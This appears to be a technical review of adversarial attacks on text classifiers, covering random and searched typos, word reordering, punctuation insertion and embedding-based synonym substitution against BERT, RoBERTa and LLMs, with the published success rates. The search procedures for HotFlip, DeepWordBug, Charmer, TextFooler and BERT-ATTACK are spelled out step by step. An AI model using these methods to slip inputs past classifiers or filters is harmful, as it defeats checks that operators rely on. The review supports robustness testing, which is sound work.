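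Zhao and colleagues added typos equal to 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. The typos hurt the models least on a task with three fixed answers, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' results on this task barely changed at the 10% rate. Results on arithmetic problems worsened much more.

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) found little loss of accuracy until about 12% of words contained an error, after which accuracy fell. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit in each of 50%, because the surrounding words often make a single typo easy to resolve. The tasks were arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions rather than ticket routing. When the same unedited questions were run twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right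 and wrong. A tester who edits a ticket once and sees a new category should therefore first check whether the original ticket always gets the same category.

Ganesh and colleagues ran the test most like ticket routing. They asked 41 open models to sort 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 listed categories, with no training examples. Among the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the clean requests correctly, typos lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for a DeepSeek model of about the same size. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, but it lost 11.7 points. A company therefore can't pick the most typo-resistant model by its accuracy on clean requests. The researchers used only one random set of typos, so small differences between models may be chance. No model had more than nine billion parameters, so the results may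 not apply to much larger ones.

Converting the requests to lowercase didn't change the accuracy of any of the 28 models at all, which suggests that the requests contained few capitals. This result therefore doesn't contradict Amazon's result for capital letters.

### How TextAttack swaps words

TextAttack's transformation for word order is `WordInnerSwapRandom`. For each position in the ticket, it picks another position at random and returns a copy of the ticket with only those two words swapped. The nine-word invoice ticket allows 36 different swaps, and the transformation returns at most nine of them at a time. Swapping "invoice" and "charge" gives "My charge shows a duplicate invoice, please refund it", which still reads as a billing request. Swapping "My" and "refund" gives "refund invoice shows a duplicate charge, please My it".

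Larger rearrangements take several rounds. To turn "password reset fails on new laptop" into "on new laptop password reset fails", the search has to make three swaps, and the first might produce "on reset fails password new laptop". The search has to keep this nonsensical text and then draw the right words to swap twice more. Since the ranked greedy search doesn't accept reorderings, a tester would need beam search or greedy search without a ranking.

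No published classification attack in TextAttack appears to use the transformation that swaps the positions of words. The library's list of classification recipes includes TextFooler, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and more than a dozen others, and none is known as a word-order attack. The library instead uses the transformation to produce extra training data. Its `SwapAugmenter` only swaps words, and TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes API* describes a second tool, Easy Data Augmentation, that combines swaps with synonyms, deletions and insertions. The extra texts normally keep the category of the original, on the assumption that swapping words doesn't change the correct category.

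### Why a word-count model ignores order

A linear model that counts single words computes the sum for category c as

s_c(x) = b_c + Σ w_{c,v} · n_v(x),

where the total runs over all words v in the vocabulary, n_v(x) is the number of times v occurs in ticket x, w_{c,v} is the weight of that word for the category, and b_c is a constant. Shuffling the ticket changes none of the counts, so every sum and every score stays the same. TF-IDF weighting makes no difference, because the rarity of a word doesn't depend on where it stands in the ticket.

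For the same reason, the model can't distinguish these two tickets:

- "I was charged after I cancelled"
- "I cancelled after I was charged"

"I was charged after I cancelled" and "I cancelled after I was charged" contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order gives them the same label. The first customer is disputing a charge, which Billing handles. The second paid and then cancelled, and may only want to know that the cancellation went through. If the service has a separate category for cancellations, the model must get at least one of the two wrong.

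A model that also counts pairs of neighbouring words can separate them, though only just. Each ticket has five pairs, and four of them ("I was", "was charged", "after I" and "I cancelled") occur in both. The sums for a category differ by

w_{c,"charged after"} − w_{c,"cancelled after"}.

If neither pair occurred in the training tickets, the difference is zero and the model is as blind to the order as before.

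BERT uses positions instead. Before the first layer, it adds a list of numbers p_i for position i to the embedding of the token there:

z_i = e(t_i) + p_i.

The word "charged" is third in the first ticket and sixth in the second, so the network receives different numbers for it. Without p_i, the layers would treat both tickets as the same collection of tokens. The position numbers let word order affect the category, but whether it does depends on what the network learned from its training texts.

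### Shuffled sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested how much fine-tuned encoders rely on word order. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six tasks with two possible answers each. They kept only examples that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers of each answer, and then rearranged the words in one sentence of each example. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct, averaged over the three models.

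| Task | All words shuffled | Three-word groups shuffled | Two nouns exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| Is the review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

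On every task except grammar, between 75% and 90% of the models' correct answers stayed the same after the words were fully shuffled, and the models' average confidence hardly fell. In the review task, which is the most like ticket routing, the model sorts a single sentence by its content, and a word such as "thrilling" can determine the answer wherever it appears.

In the grammar task, the models correctly labelled most shuffled sentences ungrammatical, which shows that encoders can detect a scrambled sentence when the task requires it. Chavan and colleagues similarly found that a simple network could use their sentence encoders' embeddings to tell shuffled TREC questions from intact ones about 90% of the time. Yet MPNet's fine-tuned classifier made little use of this information about word order, and gave 78% of the shuffled questions the same category as before.

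In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 versions of each pair by shuffling the words within both sentences, leaving no word in its original place. When RoBERTa had classified the original pair correctly, it gave the same answer for 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. When it had classified the original incorrectly, it classified 38.3% of the shuffled versions correctly. A model that only counts words would score 100% and 0% on these two measures, so RoBERTa is far from ignoring word order. InferSent, an older type of network, came closer to ignoring it, keeping 84.2% of its correct answers.

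The best-known figure from this study is that, for 98.7% of the pairs, the model answered correctly on at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This figure is much less informative, because a program guessing at random among the three answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

Later work on large language models found similar results for light edits. When Ganesh and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring words, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points across the 28 models, or 11 requests in 500, and no model lost more than 6.4 points.

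Heavier scrambling does change how these models represent text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how similarly pairs of models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. Models can still recover the general meaning, though. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), they often explained scrambled set expressions correctly while failing to put the words back in order. Neither study tested classification, but a model that can still work out a ticket's topic will usually send it to the right team.

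### How strong reordering is as an attack

An attacker can try several word orders and keep one that changes the classifier's answer. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa still answered correctly on all five full shuffles of between 62.5% and 79.6% of the examples, depending on the task. Five attempts would therefore have flipped its answer on between 20% and 38% of the texts. But people struggle to read heavily scrambled sentences, and a ticket doesn't count as an adversarial example if nobody can understand it.

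Lighter edits leave more of the ticket readable but seldom work. Exchanging two nouns changed the answer for only 2.2% of the reviews. If each of the nine exchanges that TextAttack offers for the invoice ticket had the same chance of working, one round would succeed at most about 18% of the time. The simplest synonym search in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark changed the answer for 53% of short film reviews, with an average of 24 queries. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different rules and some of the synonyms may have changed the reviews' meaning.

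Some of the flips caused by reordering are correct. If an attack turns "I was charged after I cancelled" into "I cancelled after I was charged" and the classifier moves the ticket from Billing to Cancellations, TextAttack counts this as a success, although a person would make the same change. Requiring a minimum sentence similarity would not reliably exclude such cases, because Chavan and colleagues measured average cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.98 for MPNet even after shuffling every word. Someone has to reread the flipped tickets and recategorize them.

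Reordering is therefore a weak attack on encoders and has no effect on a model that counts single words. The most practical version is probably moving whole phrases, as in "on new laptop password reset fails", because the request stays clear. Pham and colleagues ran the closest test of this when they shuffled three-word groups. The shuffling changed about 9% of the review answers, even though the groups often cut across phrases.

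## Experiments with searched character edits

A random typo often falls on a word that has little effect on the classifier's prediction. An attacker who can see the scores can target a more influential word and pick the misspelling that does the most damage. The table compares four ways to make a single edit in a sentence from a film review when attacking BERT.

| Choice of edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one edit |
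|---|---|---|
| Typo in a random word | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| Typo in the word with the largest gradient | 92.9% | 69.0% |
| Most damaging edit to the inner letters of any longer word | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Most damaging edit found anywhere in the sentence | 92.4% | 33.3% |

The first two rows come from *Adv-BERT* (2020). A word's gradient measures how much the model's error changes when the word's embedding changes slightly, so a large gradient indicates an informative word. A typo in the word with the smallest gradient left accuracy at 91.7%. The third row comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). The fourth follows from an attack success rate of 64.0% in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

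The three studies used different copies of BERT and different sentences, so the differences between the rows are approximate. Targeting an informative word raised the loss from about 7 points to 24, and also searching for the most damaging misspelling raised it to about 45. With seven or more typos per sentence, however, the random typos in *Adv-BERT* did more damage than the targeted ones.

### How three kinds of model read a misspelling

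A word-level network treats every word outside its dictionary as the same unknown word. If an attacker misspells "invoice" and "charge" in the invoice ticket, the network receives two unknown words and has to rely on "duplicate" and "refund". Gao and colleagues argue that a misspelling will seldom turn into another listed word, because there are about eight billion strings of seven letters and usually no more than 50,000 words in a dictionary. This somewhat understates the chance of producing a listed word, since real words are often spelled alike ("charge" is one letter from "change"). But most misspellings of a word have exactly the same effect, so the attacker's main task is to find the right word to misspell.

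A subword model breaks a misspelling into pieces, as BERT did with "bachand", and different typos give different pieces. Some pieces are misleading as well as uninformative. In an example from *From Tokens to Words*, adding an "f" to "development" produces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", where "elf" is an unrelated word.

A character-level model builds each word's embedding from its letters, so it can represent any string, including a typo, but the typo's embedding often ends up near a different word. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) list the nearest neighbours of several misspellings. "Owered", from "lowered", was closest to "powered" and "empowered", and "loral", from "local", was closest to "moral". They picked these examples because the original word was not among the five nearest neighbours, so an average typo probably moves a word's embedding less.

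Several newer studies support the account for subword models. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares character and word noise for five tokenizers. At a noise level of 10%, the character edits changed the token sequence six to ten times as much as the word edits. Much of this difference arises because changing 10% of characters puts a typo in about 41% of five-letter words. The splitting of misspelled words into subwords accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

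*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with PIXEL, which reads text as an image. At the highest typo rate, 40%, BERT's input grew by about 30% while PIXEL's hardly changed in length, and BERT lost a larger share of its accuracy. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) likewise found that a ModernBERT classifier lost more correct answers under unsearched character edits that added more tokens, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

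However, extra tokens may not be harmful in themselves. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models handle correctly spelled text well even when it is split into unusual pieces, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". The wrong letters therefore seem to matter as well as the splitting. But the paper tested generative language models, and BERT may be worse at recognizing a word from unusual pieces.

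### HotFlip: choosing letters by gradient

HotFlip requires full access to the model. Let J be the model's loss, a measure of error that rises as the score of the correct category falls. The model represents each character position as a row of switches, one per letter, with only the current letter's switch on. If the attack replaces letter a with letter b, the estimated change in the loss is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

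where x_a and x_b are the switches for the two letters at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every letter at every position. In a ticket of 90 letters, there are 90 × 25 = 2,250 possible substitutions, and an attacker without gradients would need a query for each.

HotFlip's gradient-based estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a letter is a large one. HotFlip therefore uses beam search with a width of ten and recalculates the gradients after each edit. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, because every later letter in the word shifts by one place. It also rejects any edit that produces a word in the model's vocabulary, which rules out changes such as "charge" to "change".

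Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network that sorts news texts from the AG News collection into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They allowed edits to 10% of the characters. With substitutions alone, the attack succeeded on 98.16% of the texts. The network's error rate before the attack was 8.27%, so its accuracy fell from about 92% to about 2%. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, from world news with a score of 0.57 to science and technology with 0.95.

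In a second experiment, on a tenth of the test set, Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the wrong category reached a given score. When the required score was 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. At 0.9, it still fooled the network on more than 90% of the texts. A ticket service with a threshold of 0.80 would have routed those texts automatically.

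HotFlip can't be applied directly to BERT, because BERT's input is subword tokens and there is no gradient for a single letter. Subword encoders have since replaced most networks of the type HotFlip attacked, so HotFlip's success rate against them is now mainly of historical interest.

### DeepWordBug's published results

DeepWordBug needs access only to the classifier's scores. The original 2018 experiments covered eight datasets and two kinds of network, a word-level LSTM and a character-level convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. The table shows the four datasets closest to ticket routing or spam filtering. The attack used substitutions, with a total edit distance of up to 30 per text.

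| Dataset | Categories | Average words | Word-level: clean | Random words | DeepWordBug | Character-level: clean | Random letters | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 41 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 24.8% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 85 | 73.4% | 65.7% | 23.5% | 71.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 54 | 98.7% | 95.2% | 25.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 74.9% |
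| Enron email (spam) | 2 | 190 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 48.1% | 95.6% | 85.5% | 76.4% |

These figures use the ranking based on the text before and after each word for the word-level network, and the placeholder ranking for the character-level network. The choice of ranking mattered more than the choice of edit. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the edits on the word-level network, except that swaps did worse because each one uses two units of edit distance. Changing the dictionary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

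The original algorithm keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the category has already changed. Thirty substitutions in 30 different words would misspell about three-quarters of an average AG News text. Random edits lowered the word-level network's accuracy by only 1.2 points, which seems too small a drop for that much misspelling. In *Adv-BERT*, ten random typos in a single sentence cut accuracy from 92.9% to 39.3%. The random edits in the DeepWordBug experiment may have hit the same words repeatedly or fallen on padding. If so, ranking the words helps less than the table indicates.

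Many of the edited texts also fooled networks that the attack had not queried. Gao and colleagues tested this with four LSTMs that differed in design or word embeddings. Texts made to fool one lowered the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. This supports the plan of training a substitute model and attacking that first. However, the four models were similar, and the attack made up to 30 edits to each text.

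### One or two edits

Pruthi and colleagues set much stricter rules. Their attack may swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It can't change stopwords, words shorter than four letters, or the first or last letter of any word. They chose these rules because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled.

The attack uses the model's confidence scores. It first tries each permitted single edit until one changes the category. If none does, it keeps the edit that lowered the model's confidence most and tries every permitted edit on the remaining words. This two-step search can miss the best pair of edits, so the true accuracy under two edits may be lower than the reported figure.

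Pruthi and colleagues tested four models that sort film-review sentences into two categories. The table below shows three of the models, the first two of which are LSTMs. The columns for single types of edit show accuracy after one edit.

| Model | Clean | Swap | Delete | Keyboard | Insert | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 79.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
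| Character-level | 70.3% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was 11 points ahead of the word-level model before any edits and 13 points behind it after one. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can create. They define a model's sensitivity as the number of distinct inputs it receives divided by the number of edits tried. Under their rules, "invoice" allows 4 swaps, 5 deletions, about 20 keyboard replacements and about 150 insertions, or roughly 180 misspellings. A word-level model treats nearly all of these as the same unknown word, so its sensitivity is close to 1/180. BERT splits each one into a different series of tokens, so its sensitivity is 1.

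The results fit this explanation well. For BERT and the character-level model, edit types with more options do more damage, from swaps with the fewest to insertions with the most. The difference between swaps and insertions is 18 points for BERT and 20 for the character-level model, but only about four for the word-level model.

The result also held outside film reviews. When BERT classified 200 pairs of sentences as paraphrases or not, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% after one edit and to 31.0% after two.

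An attack that makes few edits can still need many queries. The attack is allowed to change six words in the invoice ticket, and these allow about 1,000 different single edits. In the worked example of the DeepWordBug recipe, the attack needed 15 queries and changed two words.

### What the limits mean for a 15-word ticket

A 15-word ticket has roughly 90 characters, counting the spaces. A maximum edit distance of 30 allows edits to a third of them, so it hardly restricts an attack. HotFlip's limit of 10% would allow nine edits, enough to change more than half the words. One or two edits leave at least 13 words unchanged.

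The same limit can be strict for a long text. Thirty edits change only a small part of a 500-word email thread, and the unchanged words may be enough to determine the category. A success rate at an edit distance of 30 is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the texts.

The average number of edits an attack actually used is more informative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several attacks on the BERT models that TextAttack's developers provide. The SST-2 sentences average about 106 characters, a little longer than a 15-word ticket, and the AG News texts are more than twice as long as the SST-2 sentences.

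| Attack | SST-2: success | Average edit distance | AG News: success | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.9% | 2.2 | 90.0% | 6.3 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 98.5% | 3.7 |

On the short sentences, DeepWordBug used about an eighth of its allowance. TextBugger, which mixes letter edits with synonyms, had lower success rates than DeepWordBug on both datasets, at 68.5% and 50.9%.

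### Charmer: more queries and fewer edits

Charmer is the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed themselves. Like DeepWordBug, it has score access and works greedily, but it ranks positions in the text rather than words. It counts every character and every gap between characters as a position, so a 90-character ticket has 181. Each round has four steps:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, replacing the character there if there is one, and measure how much closer the model comes to a wrong answer.
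2. Keep the 20 positions where this had the largest effect.
3. Try every character of the alphabet at each of these positions, and also try deleting what is there.
4. Keep the best edit, and stop if the category has changed. Otherwise rank all the positions again.

Charmer repeats its ranking after every edit, which avoids the weakness of DeepWordBug's single ranking. It can also edit first letters, change the same word twice and insert spaces, so "invoice" can become "inv oice". With an alphabet of 60 characters, one round on a 90-character ticket takes about 181 + 20 × 61 = 1,401 queries.

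Charmer flipped 64% of the correctly classified SST-2 sentences with a single edit and all of them with up to ten. It needed 1.47 edits per sentence on average, which works out to about 2.3 for the sentences that a single edit did not flip. The model's accuracy was 92% with no edits, 33% with one edit allowed and 0% with up to ten.

Charmer remains effective without the freedom to edit anywhere. When restricted to lowercase letters and to rules much like those of Pruthi and colleagues, it still succeeded on 96.7% of the sentences, with an average of 1.86 edits. These rules matter far more when a spelling corrector processes the text before the model does.

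RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, was hardly more robust. Charmer fooled it on 99.5% of the SST-2 sentences, with 1.76 edits on average. A faster version of Charmer that tries only one position per round also fooled Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model from 2023, on 95.5% of the sentences.

### Hyphens and apostrophes

An attacker can also insert punctuation without changing any letters, as in "in-voice" or "refu'nd". BERT reads the mark as a separate token between two fragments of the word. *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) modified DeepWordBug to insert only hyphens and apostrophes. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 17.4%. The attack changed 18% of the words, which would be about three in a 15-word ticket, and took an average of 75 queries.

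This version tried every position in a word, whereas the DeepWordBug recipe tries one random instance of each edit, so comparing the two would favour punctuation. Formento and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which every attack inserted a single kind of character and had the same number of queries. Punctuation still had an advantage, but a small one. Apostrophes left BERT's accuracy between 1.6 and 5.2 points lower than any letter from a to m did, and hyphens lowered it only slightly more than most letters did.

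Its larger advantage is that it passes filters more easily. The sentence encoder gave the punctuated texts a similarity of 0.96 to 1.00 to the originals, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for texts with ordinary DeepWordBug edits. A minimum-similarity rule would therefore remove hardly any of the punctuated texts.

### Newer encoders and other languages

Few tests of searched character edits use encoders newer than BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) includes one on ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The classifier predicted which of two long answers people preferred, and it was right only about 65% of the time before any attack. DeepWordBug changed its prediction on 25% of the 1,416 test items, compared with 15.6% for TextFooler. If the 25% is a share of all the items, the attack success rate was about 38%.

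This is well below the 81% for BERT on short sentences, but it doesn't show that ModernBERT is more robust, because an edit distance of 30 is a much tighter limit for a pair of long answers than for a single sentence. The task has little in common with ticket routing. The misspelled texts also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth, although the attack never queried that model.

The newest test in another language, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026), attacked five encoders that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. One attack inserted diacritics, the optional marks that show vowels. Another replaced letters with similar-looking ones, many of which differ by a single dot. The third changed spellings to imitate another dialect.

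| Encoder | Clean | Diacritics | Similar letters | Dialect spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |

These attacks do not rank words or letters by importance. But lost information alone can't explain an accuracy of 0% or 2% with two categories, since a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Alajmi and colleagues write that they made separate adversarial examples for each model, so their program probably kept trying edits until the model's answer changed.

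It also made many edits. For AraBERT, inserting diacritics changed about 15% of the text, or 13 to 14 characters in a 90-character ticket, and replacing letters changed 31%. Some of the diacritics may also have changed the correct answer, because the same Arabic letters can form different words with different vowels. The original tweets contained no diacritics, so a service with similar tickets could delete the marks before classification without losing anything its model had learned from.

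MARBERT withstood all three attacks, even though the program changed a larger share of its texts than of AraBERT's. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT was more robust because it was trained on tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts, while AraBERT was trained mainly on formal Arabic. They didn't test this explanation, and the two encoders differ in other ways.

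## Experiments with embedding-based word substitution

A spelling checker can undo many typos, but it can't detect that an attacker has replaced "invoice" with "receipt", because "receipt" is spelled correctly. Many attacks use a word embedding to find such replacements, so their results depend on which words the embedding places close together.

### How counter-fitting separates opposites

Opposites lie close together in an ordinary embedding because they occur in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that used this list could turn "the new plan is too expensive" into "the new plan is too inexpensive".

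Counter-fitting takes a finished embedding and moves the words, using 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from two lexical databases. It measures the distance between two embeddings as d = 1 − cos(u, v) and minimises the sum of three penalties:

- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which disappears once their embeddings are at least at right angles
- d for each pair of synonyms, which disappears only when their embeddings point in the same direction
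- max(0, d_new − d_old) for each word and its original neighbours, which discourages related words from drifting apart

The last penalty makes a word's old neighbours move with it, so the lists also affect words that are not on them. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

Mrkšić and colleagues compared the embeddings with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, whose counter-fitted version TextAttack uses. The average human annotator reached 0.78. Counter-fitting corrected "north" and "south", which Paragram had rated as far too similar, but it left errors in the ratings of "dinner" and "breakfast" and of "bride" and "groom".

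General word lists can't include every distinction that matters to a help desk. "Mac" and "Windows" are not antonyms in a dictionary, but swapping them changes the meaning of a ticket, so a classifier may be right to send it to a different specialist. Mrkšić and colleagues had the same problem with a restaurant-booking system and solved it by listing all the cuisines as antonyms of each other. A tester could do this with product names. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes another weakness of counter-fitting. The method pulls the words in each pair together or pushes them apart without considering where they stand relative to other words.

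### Good and bad neighbours for ticket words

The candidates to replace "charge" are the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of "charge". The examples below were chosen by hand to show possible good and bad substitutions, not generated from an embedding.

| Word and ticket | Good substitute | Wrong sense | Related word that changes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charge" in "a duplicate charge" | fee | accusation | refund |
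| "order" in "cancel my order" | purchase | command | delivery |
| "account" in "my account is locked" | profile | narrative | password |

A simplified calculation shows why a similarity threshold doesn't keep out the wrong senses of a word. Suppose "charge" has two equally common meanings, fee and accusation, whose embeddings f and a have length 1 and are at right angles. If the embedding of "charge" points along their sum, f + a, its cosine similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Both "fee" and "accusation" pass the minimum of 0.7 in the TextFooler paper. With a third equally common meaning, such as electrical charge, each similarity drops to 1/√3, or about 0.58. All three meanings, including the right one, now fall below the paper's minimum but pass the minimum of 0.5 in TextAttack's recipe. No threshold can select the financial sense, because "charge" is equally close to each meaning.

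A part-of-speech filter doesn't help here either, since "fee" and "accusation" are both nouns. Jin and colleagues report a case of this error from TextFooler, which changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" can replace "show" only in the sense of giving evidence.

### A genetic search with a language model as a filter

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used the surrounding words to screen the neighbours. Their attack has score access and builds each edited text as follows:

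1. Choose a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and leaving out articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted version of GloVe, dropping any beyond a maximum distance.
3. Keep the four that fit the context best according to a language model trained on a billion words of text.
4. Use the one that raises the wrong category's score most.

The genetic algorithm uses these steps to make its first 60 edited texts and to edit every text it creates by combining two others.

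The attack targeted an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review and succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating steps 1 to 4 on a single text, without a population, succeeded on 52%. However, this simpler search chose words at random, so the result doesn't show that a genetic algorithm beats a greedy search that ranks the words first.

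Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences they edited averaged nine words, the length of the invoice ticket, and the limit of 25% allowed only two substitutions. The genetic attack still succeeded on 70% of them. The simpler search never succeeded under this limit, so Alzantot and colleagues didn't report its results.

### TextFooler's results

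TextFooler ranked words instead of choosing them at random. Jin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts from each of five classification tasks. These are the results for BERT.

| Task | Categories | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
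| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Fake news | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

News topics are the closest of these to ticket categories. On news texts, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 12.5%, flipping the predictions for about 87% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. The attack changed nine or ten words in an average news text, and the same share of a 15-word ticket would be about three words. It used about eight queries per word on both news texts and film-review sentences, so a 15-word ticket would take roughly 125 queries.

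The length of the IMDB reviews did little to protect them. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average review, which was enough to mislead the classifier because it chose those words for their influence on the prediction.

BERT was harder to fool than the older networks. On news topic classification, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a word-level LSTM to 3.8% and that of a convolutional network to 1.5%, and it changed fewer words than it did against BERT.

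In a control experiment, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the same way but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy on news topics then fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the ranked attack. On film-review sentences it fell to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues, however, found that ranking raised the success rate on short film reviews by only two points. The results probably differ because the random search in their benchmark could go on to other words until it succeeded. If so, ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change, which matters most when that number is strictly limited.

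The sentence-similarity filter made less difference. Without it, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 6.2% instead of 11.5% on film-review sentences, and 11.2% instead of 13.6% on IMDB.

The attack also worked better on some categories than on others. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake, but much harder to do the reverse. A ticket classifier may have similar differences between its categories, which an average success rate would hide.

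TextFooler's edits transferred poorly to other models. Among the IMDB reviews edited to fool BERT, the convolutional network still classified 84.1% correctly and the LSTM 85.1%. These models also misclassify about one in ten unedited reviews, so few of the errors are clearly due to the attack. Transfer was much weaker than Gao and colleagues reported for heavily misspelled texts, which hinders an outsider who can only practise on a substitute model. Newer methods try to address this limitation. *SEP-Attack* (2026) selects synonyms using several substitute models at once, and *LBA* (2026) attacks with label-only access and a small number of queries.

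### Letting a language model propose the words

Alzantot and colleagues used a language model only to filter candidate substitutes from a word embedding. BERT can generate candidates directly, because it was originally trained to fill in missing words.

*BERT-ATTACK* gives BERT the whole text and uses its most likely predictions at a word's position as candidate replacements. The word stays visible because, if it were hidden, BERT could fill the gap in "I like the ___" with "dog" as easily as with "cat". If BERT's tokenizer splits the word into pieces, the attack tries combinations of predictions for the pieces and keeps the most fluent ones. A single run of BERT supplies candidates for every position. The paper compares the attack with its two predecessors on a BERT classifier that sorts news by topic.

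| Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

TextFooler used about a tenth of the genetic search's queries and fooled BERT far more often. Using BERT to propose substitutes reduced the number of changed words by 30% and the queries by 40% compared with TextFooler, but lowered accuracy by only two more points. The attacks also used different filters and searches, so we can't tell from the table how much of each gain came from better candidates.

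BERT can propose antonyms as substitutes, the problem that counter-fitting was meant to solve, because words like "enable" and "disable" fit the same gap. BERT-ATTACK removes antonyms with a synonym dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. It doesn't filter them when attacking news topic classifiers, and an attack on support tickets with the same settings wouldn't either.

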